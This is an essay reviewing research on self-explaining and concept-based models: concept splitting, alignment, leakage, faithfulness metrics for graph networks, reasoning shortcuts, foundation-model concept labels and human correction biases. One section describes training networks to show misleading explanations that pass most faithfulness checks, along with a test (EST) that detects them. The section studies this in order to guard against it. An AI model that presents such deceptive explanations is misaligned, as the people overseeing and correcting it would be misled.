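The question "bird or background?" is easy to answer, but a patch can lie on the bird and still belong to a concept that mixes different things. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), which Teso co-authored, addresses learned parts that respond to two things, such as heads and wings. Its method, YoursProtoP, asks a person to sort the patches that activate such a part into concept A, concept B or something else. It then duplicates the part and trains one copy on each concept, while the rest of the network stays frozen.

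They recruited 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets, and showed them the ten parts that an automatic search had ranked as most mixed.

| Dataset | Parts judged inconsistent | Split parts judged more consistent | Agreement between participants on sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The low agreement on cats and dogs may mean that those parts mixed more than two concepts, which the method cannot separate in one step. The improvement ratings are also weak evidence, because participants rated the results of splits they had just requested and knew which version was new.

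A more objective measure is purity, the share of a part's patches that show its most common body part. Purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 on the bird photographs, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But the automatic search had chosen those splits, so the result is stronger evidence for the splitting procedure than for the value of human feedback. On a synthetic bird dataset, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

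### What it means for a concept to be understood

Splitting concepts by eye presupposes some standard for a good one. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) proposed such a standard in *GlanceNets*. They assume that a set of underlying factors, such as an object's colour, shape and position, produces each image, and that people understand some of these factors. A model's concept is aligned with such a factor if it meets two conditions:

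- **Disentanglement:** fixing the factor fixes the concept's value, whatever the other factors do.
- **Monotonicity:** as the factor increases, the concept's value moves in only one direction.

Let $o$ be the value of the horse classifier's outline feature and $t$ the value of its tag feature. A concept equal to $2o+1$ is aligned with the outline because it only rescales and shifts $o$. A concept equal to $o+t$ fails the first condition because the tag affects it. Alignment is stricter than disentanglement because a concept equal to $|o|$ meets the first condition but fails the second. Its value is 1 both when the outline is clearly there and when it is clearly missing.

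Earlier work had shown that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Based on this definition of alignment, Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot be guaranteed under those conditions either, and they name self-explaining networks that learn their own concepts as an approach with this limitation. Concept labels can help, even if only a small share of the examples have them.

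Concept labels are not enough to prevent leakage, in which a concept carries information about something it is not supposed to represent. Marconato and colleagues discuss an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a model learned two concepts, "4" and "5", from labelled examples of handwritten digits. The experimenters then gave it only other digits. The values of the two concepts still distinguished odd digits from even ones significantly better than chance, although neither concept should carry information about a 3 or an 8. More labels for 4 and 5 would not have helped, since the model had never learned how to handle other digits.

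Marconato and colleagues designed GlanceNets in response. These networks use concept labels and reject unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on 4s and 5s might reject a 3 because the digit's internal representation is far from those of both classes, and an 8 because the network cannot reconstruct the image well. In their experiments, GlanceNets aligned better with the intended concepts than earlier models and prevented leakage from affecting predictions. However, rejection does not protect against a spurious feature in the training data, because inputs with that feature, such as tagged horses, are familiar to the network.

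*GlanceNets* used the factors behind an image as a stand-in for the concepts in a person's mind. In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues model the person separately, because people differ in how they understand concepts. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, but the word means nothing to a patient. Even a familiar concept label may mean different things to the annotator and to the expert who later reads the explanation. Alignment is therefore hard to measure outside artificial datasets, because the relevant factors and the person's understanding of them are rarely available.

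In 2019, Teso argued that people need to see the weights the model really uses, but a faithful weight on a misunderstood concept still misleads them. Suppose the horse classifier has a single concept. The person takes it to mean "horse outline", but its detector computes $0.2\,o+0.8\,t$, and the classifier outputs "horse" when this value is positive.

| Photograph | Outline | Tag | Value of the concept | Weight shown and used | Prediction |
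|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged horse | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | Horse |
| Untagged horse | 1 | −1 | −0.6 | 1 | Not a horse |
| Tagged car | −1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | Horse |

On the tagged horse, the explanation is "horse outline, weight 1", and the weight is the one the classifier used. The person has no reason to object. Marking the concept as irrelevant would remove the outline along with the tag. Labelling the concept on untagged horses would expose the fault, because the detector outputs −0.6 there instead of 1. Labelling it only on tagged horses and untagged cars would not expose the fault, because the detector gets both exactly right.

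## Tests of whether self-explaining models are faithful and understood

Teso's 2019 argument depends on three assumptions: that self-explaining networks give faithful explanations, that people understand what those explanations refer to, and that the corrections people give are reliable. He and his co-authors have since tested all three. Most of their work on faithfulness concerns graph neural networks. These take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and repeatedly update each node's numbers using those of its neighbours.

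A self-explaining graph network usually has an extractor, which selects part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier, which predicts the label from that part. CALIMOCHO's network instead shows a weight for every feature, so a result about one design doesn't necessarily hold for the other.

### Measuring faithfulness by altering the input

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023), a preliminary study that Teso co-authored, compared the explanations of four self-explainable graph neural networks with random subgraphs of the same size. One of its scores is 0 if the explanation alone leads to the same predicted probabilities as the whole graph, and rises towards 1 as the predictions diverge. A network called PIGNN+P scored 0.07 on a set of chemical compounds, against 0.16 for random subgraphs. On an artificial dataset, where it classified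 every test graph correctly, it scored 0.50, which was worse than the 0.42 for random subgraphs. Another network had a perfect 0.00 on a second chemical dataset, but so did random subgraphs, so that score is not evidence that its explanations were faithful.

Christiansen and colleagues suggested one reason for the poor results. Some of these networks compare the graph with learned examples, and their explanations are faithful at that level. But translating a match with a learned example back into particular nodes and edges is inexact, so the resulting explanation is no longer guaranteed to be faithful.

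Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, put the various measures into a common form. An explanation $R$ is sufficient if changes to the rest of the graph leave the prediction alone, and necessary if changes to $R$ itself affect the prediction. The corresponding quantities are

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_R}\bigl[\Delta(G,G')\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_C}\bigl[\Delta(G,G')\bigr],$$

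where $\Delta$ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when an altered graph $G'$ replaces the original $G$. The distribution $p_R$ produces altered graphs that keep the explanation, and $p_C$ produces ones that keep everything else. Azzolin and colleagues rescale the two quantities to $e^{-\mathrm{Suf}}$ and $1-e^{-\mathrm{Nec}}$, so that higher is better, and take their harmonic mean as the overall faithfulness. An explanation with rescaled values of 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.18.

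Faithfulness measures disagree because they alter the graph in different ways. If a network relies on node features and ignores edges, deleting only edges will reveal nothing wrong with any explanation, while erasing features may reveal a great deal wrong. Azzolin and colleagues proved that two choices of alterations can give scores at opposite ends of the scale. In their experiment, changing the alterations also swapped the two highest-ranked networks, though by margins close to the variation between training runs. The proof is therefore a better reason than the experiment to distrust a faithfulness score reported without a description of the alterations.

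Several common measures of necessity also fail to penalise padding an explanation with irrelevant edges. Suppose only one edge matters to a prediction, and one explanation lists that edge alone while another lists it with nine irrelevant ones. Deleting the whole explanation removes the important edge in both cases, so both get the same score. Deleting each listed edge with a probability of 0.3 does not separate them either, since the important edge is removed 30% of the time in both cases. But if the test deletes exactly one listed edge at random, it always removes the important edge from the short explanation and removes it from the padded one only one time in ten. Azzolin and colleagues therefore fix the number of deletions for a whole dataset. Padding matters to someone correcting a model because she may waste effort marking features that the model does not use.

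### When perfect faithfulness is useless

An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but uninformative. Azzolin and colleagues proved this for ordinary graph networks that are injective, which means they never map different inputs to the same internal representation. Any change within such a network's reach changes its output. The only perfectly faithful explanation is therefore the whole graph if the network labels graphs, or everything within two steps of the node if it labels nodes and has two layers. This is true whatever the network has learned, so the explanation can't be used to tell a good model from a bad one.

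This result need not apply to networks with a separate extractor and classifier. If the classifier receives only the selected part of the graph, changes elsewhere need not affect the prediction, and a small explanation can be perfectly faithful. In practice, information from the rest of the graph still reaches the classifier. Many extractors give irrelevant edges a low score instead of zero. Some classifiers use node representations that the extractor has already mixed with those of neighbouring nodes, and some average over the whole graph in their last step.

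Restricting that last step to the explanation raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons on datasets where a small explanation made sense. Forcing irrelevant scores to exactly zero improved one network, RAGE, on all four datasets, but reduced the accuracy of another, GSAT, from 92% to 53% on one of them, probably because exact zeros make gradient-based training difficult. Even if the classifier used only the explanation, a change elsewhere in the graph could still alter the prediction, because the extractor sees the whole graph and might select a different explanation.

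Azzolin and colleagues also proved that a network can select exactly the part of the graph that should determine the label and still fail to generalise, if the rest of the graph still influences its output. Across three networks and three artificial datasets, explanations that were more faithful and closer to the correct part were associated with smaller differences in performance between familiar and unfamiliar data (a correlation of −0.83). This supports the 2019 premise that faithfulness matters separately from plausibility.

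### Explanations that only encode the answer

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, found a more serious failure, in which a model can predict perfectly while its explanations include nothing that determined the predictions. They constructed graphs of red and blue nodes, with a positive label if blue outnumbers red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, so these two nodes cannot help to predict the label. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node as the explanation for a positive graph and the green node for a negative one. The classifier needs only the selected node's colour to predict the label.

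Azzolin and colleagues proved that solutions of this kind achieve the best possible value of the training objective in five published designs, so training does not inherently discourage them. They also produced such solutions deliberately by rewarding three networks for displaying chosen irrelevant nodes as explanations, such as background pixels in handwritten digits or punctuation in film reviews. In 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, the displayed explanations matched the chosen nodes with an F1 of at least 0.92, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. The same method can make a network display explanations that look right to people while the network relies on something else.

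Existing measures often missed the deception. On the coloured graphs, one measure of sufficiency flagged at most 3% of the planted explanations. The researchers' own test, EST, keeps the explanation, tries many combinations of the remaining nodes and edges, and records the largest change in the prediction. A graph with five red and three blue nodes shows why the combinations matter:

| Nodes kept | Does blue outnumber red? | Explanation | Prediction |
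|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | Green | Negative |
| Green only | No | Green | Negative |
| Green, violet and the three blue nodes | Yes | Violet | Positive |

Removing everything except the green node doesn't change the prediction, so a test that stops there would accept the explanation, but the last row shows that it is unfaithful. With 50 alterations per graph, EST detected about half of the planted explanations on this dataset and at least 94% on the handwritten digits and a set of molecules. It tends to reject explanations too readily, since an altered graph may change the prediction merely because it looks unlike anything in the training data.

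Ordinary training produced such explanations too. On the handwritten digits, a network called SMGNN reached 87% accuracy while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT, with 95% accuracy on the same images, highlighted the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2.4%. The researchers had tuned the networks towards small explanations, so these figures do not show how common the fault is under default settings. A low rejection rate does not always mean the explanations are good. On the film reviews, GSAT passed every test by presenting the whole input as its explanation.

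These findings show that a self-explaining design does not guarantee faithfulness in graph networks. The experiments did not include CALIMOCHO's network, but the earlier horse classifier, in which the tag's influence was hidden in the outline's weight, has the same weakness. In both designs, the part that computes the explanation receives the whole input and can use the explanation to pass on the answer. The experiments do not show how often training would lead CALIMOCHO's network to do this. Corrections still need faithful explanations, because a person who sees only the violet node would try to repair a network that was counting correctly.

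### Correct labels from unintended concepts

A model can learn a reasoning shortcut, a solution that gives correct labels from concepts with unintended meanings. This is one reason its concepts may not mean what a person thinks. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that sees two handwritten digits and must say whether their sum is odd. Given a 3 and an 8, the model should add them to get 11 and answer "odd". But it can also read every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0. The sum is then 1, so the answer is still "odd", and the model also answers correctly for every other pair. The mistake cannot be detected from the labels, even if the designer has programmed the correct rule for adding the digits.

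When the model learns the rule as well, the rule can also go wrong. Suppose the training pairs never have an even digit followed by an odd one. A model that reads only odd and even can then subtract the second value from the first and answer "odd" if the result is 1:

| Digits | In training data? | Values the model reads | Difference | Answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | Yes | 0, 0 | 0 | Even | Even |
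| 3, 5 | Yes | 1, 1 | 0 | Even | Even |
| 3, 8 | Yes | 1, 0 | 1 | Odd | Odd |
| 8, 3 | No | 0, 1 | −1 | Even | Odd |

The task determines whether such shortcuts exist. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries. If swapping two concepts leaves every training constraint satisfied, the model cannot learn from the data which is which. Training the model to predict the sum itself breaks many symmetries. If the rule is addition and the same detector reads both digits, then to fit a pair of 3s labelled "6", the detector must read each as 3.

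Bortolotti and colleagues give general conditions under which a model must learn the intended meanings of its concepts. They allow harmless differences, such as reordered concepts or reversed signs, if the learned rule compensates for them. They assume that the input fully determines the true concepts, that those concepts fully determine the label, and that the model cannot improve its predictions by hedging between concept values. Under these assumptions, if no shortcut that assigns definite values fits the training data, every model that fits the data perfectly has learned the intended meanings. The designer can try to rule out such shortcuts by labelling concepts, training on several tasks that share them, or making the model process each object separately.

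Their experiments included the self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, on which CALIMOCHO builds, and DeepProbLog, which receives the correct rule in advance. The scores are F1:

| Model | Task | Labels | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network | Sum | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Self-explaining network | Is the sum odd? | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| DeepProbLog | Sum | 0.98 | 0.99 | Given |
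| DeepProbLog | Is the sum odd? | 0.99 | 0.43 | Given |

On the second task, the predicted labels are nearly perfect, but the concepts are wrong about half the time or more. The self-explaining network does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so its results show that the problem also occurs where the theorem does not apply.

A further test used the incomplete training pairs from the example above. The researchers gave a concept-based model concept labels, direct training on the rule using the true digits, both, or neither:

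| Extra supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, even digit before odd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Correcting one stage was not enough, which supports the later decision by Bontempelli and colleagues to let people correct both concepts and weights. In CALIMOCHO's experiments, only the rule was in doubt, because the features were pixels with fixed meanings. The results weaken the 2019 argument for networks that learn their own concepts, because a person can't be sure what the weights apply to.

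### Concept labels from foundation models

Concept labels help, but getting them from experts is expensive. An obvious substitute is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, which can label photographs for concepts such as a necktie or a curved beak. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with expert ones. They measured precision (the share of the model's positive labels that were right) and recall (the share of actual positives it found), averaging each over the concepts.

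| Images | Best annotator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Celebrity faces | LLaVA | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Computer-generated shapes | CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The labels were worst for the simplest images, possibly because these were artificial renderings unlike the annotators' training data. The annotators were small models even by 2025 standards, and current ones would probably do better.

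The second finding depends less on the choice of annotator. On the celebrity faces, concept-based models trained on machine-made labels predicted the person's recorded gender with an F1 of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a model trained on expert labels. But their concepts matched the experts' much less well, scoring 0.32 to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the expert-trained model. Someone who judged these models by their predictions would choose the ones with less trustworthy explanations. On the birds, where the best annotations were good, one model came closer to the expert-trained one, with a concept score of 0.79 compared with 0.91.

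The model trained on expert labels still leaked information on the face images, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 means no leakage. Foundation models can therefore reduce the labour of labelling concepts, but someone still has to check the concepts.

### How reliable are people's corrections?

Even with faithful weights and well-understood concepts, the method depends on the person correcting the model. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), which Teso co-authored, examined whether the order in which people see a model's mistakes distorts their corrections. Nourani and colleagues had reported in 2021 that people who saw correct behaviour first relied on a system too much and made more mistakes themselves. But those participants chose what to inspect and could not correct the system, so Pesenti and colleagues designed a task closer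 to explanatory interactive learning.

Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing a face and a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found it. The classifier was fictitious. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images each. The box was right 60% of the time for everyone, but its mistakes came mostly early for some participants, mostly late for others, and evenly throughout for the rest. Accuracy is the share of the true face area that the participant's box covered, and agreement is the share of the classifier's box that the participant's box covered.

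| Correct boxes, first half → second half | Accuracy, all images | Agreement with wrong boxes, difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| 40% → 80% | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 60% → 60% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 80% → 40% | 0.76 | 0.24 |

People who saw many mistakes early were slightly less likely to follow wrong boxes on difficult images, but they reported almost the same trust as the other groups. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. The boxes in the first session were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group, and the second session was identical for everyone. In the second session, accuracy was 0.78 in every group, and agreement with the model did not differ significantly between groups.

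Difficulty mattered far more than order. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 0.88 on easy images to 0.62 on difficult ones. When a difficult image came with a correctly placed box, participants' final boxes covered only 67% of the face on average, so some of their corrections made a correct explanation worse. A learning method that treats every correction as exact would learn those errors, which is a reason to prefer a penalty designed for imperfect corrections, such as CALIMOCHO's.

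The study supports the assumption that people can give useful corrections, at least on tasks where everyone is an expert. Finding a face is a familiar skill, and moving a box is simpler than judging the weight of a pixel or the meaning of a concept. The study did not train a model on the answers, so it does not show how much these corrections would have improved one.

### Withholding poor explanations

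A system can also use people's judgments to determine when to withhold a prediction. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) developed REX, which passes a case to a person when the explanation seems poor. REX learns from explanations that people have rated and from automatic measures of faithfulness and stability. Users can also flag individual features with wrong weights, much as in CAIPI, but the flags train only the part that rejects explanations, not the predictor.

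In tests on five datasets with simulated ratings, REX was better than the alternatives at ranking good explanations above poor ones. Its scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The usual approach, rejecting predictions with low confidence, scored only 0.24 on a sleep dataset, so more confident predictions there tended to have worse explanations. REX also outperformed the alternatives on 1,050 explanations that the researchers collected, each rated by five people.

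REX is better suited to a model in use than to one still being corrected. Under its ratings, an explanation is poor if it is unfaithful, unstable or implausible, so REX would also withhold the faithful but implausible explanations that expose a model's faults. In explanatory active learning, those explanations should come first.
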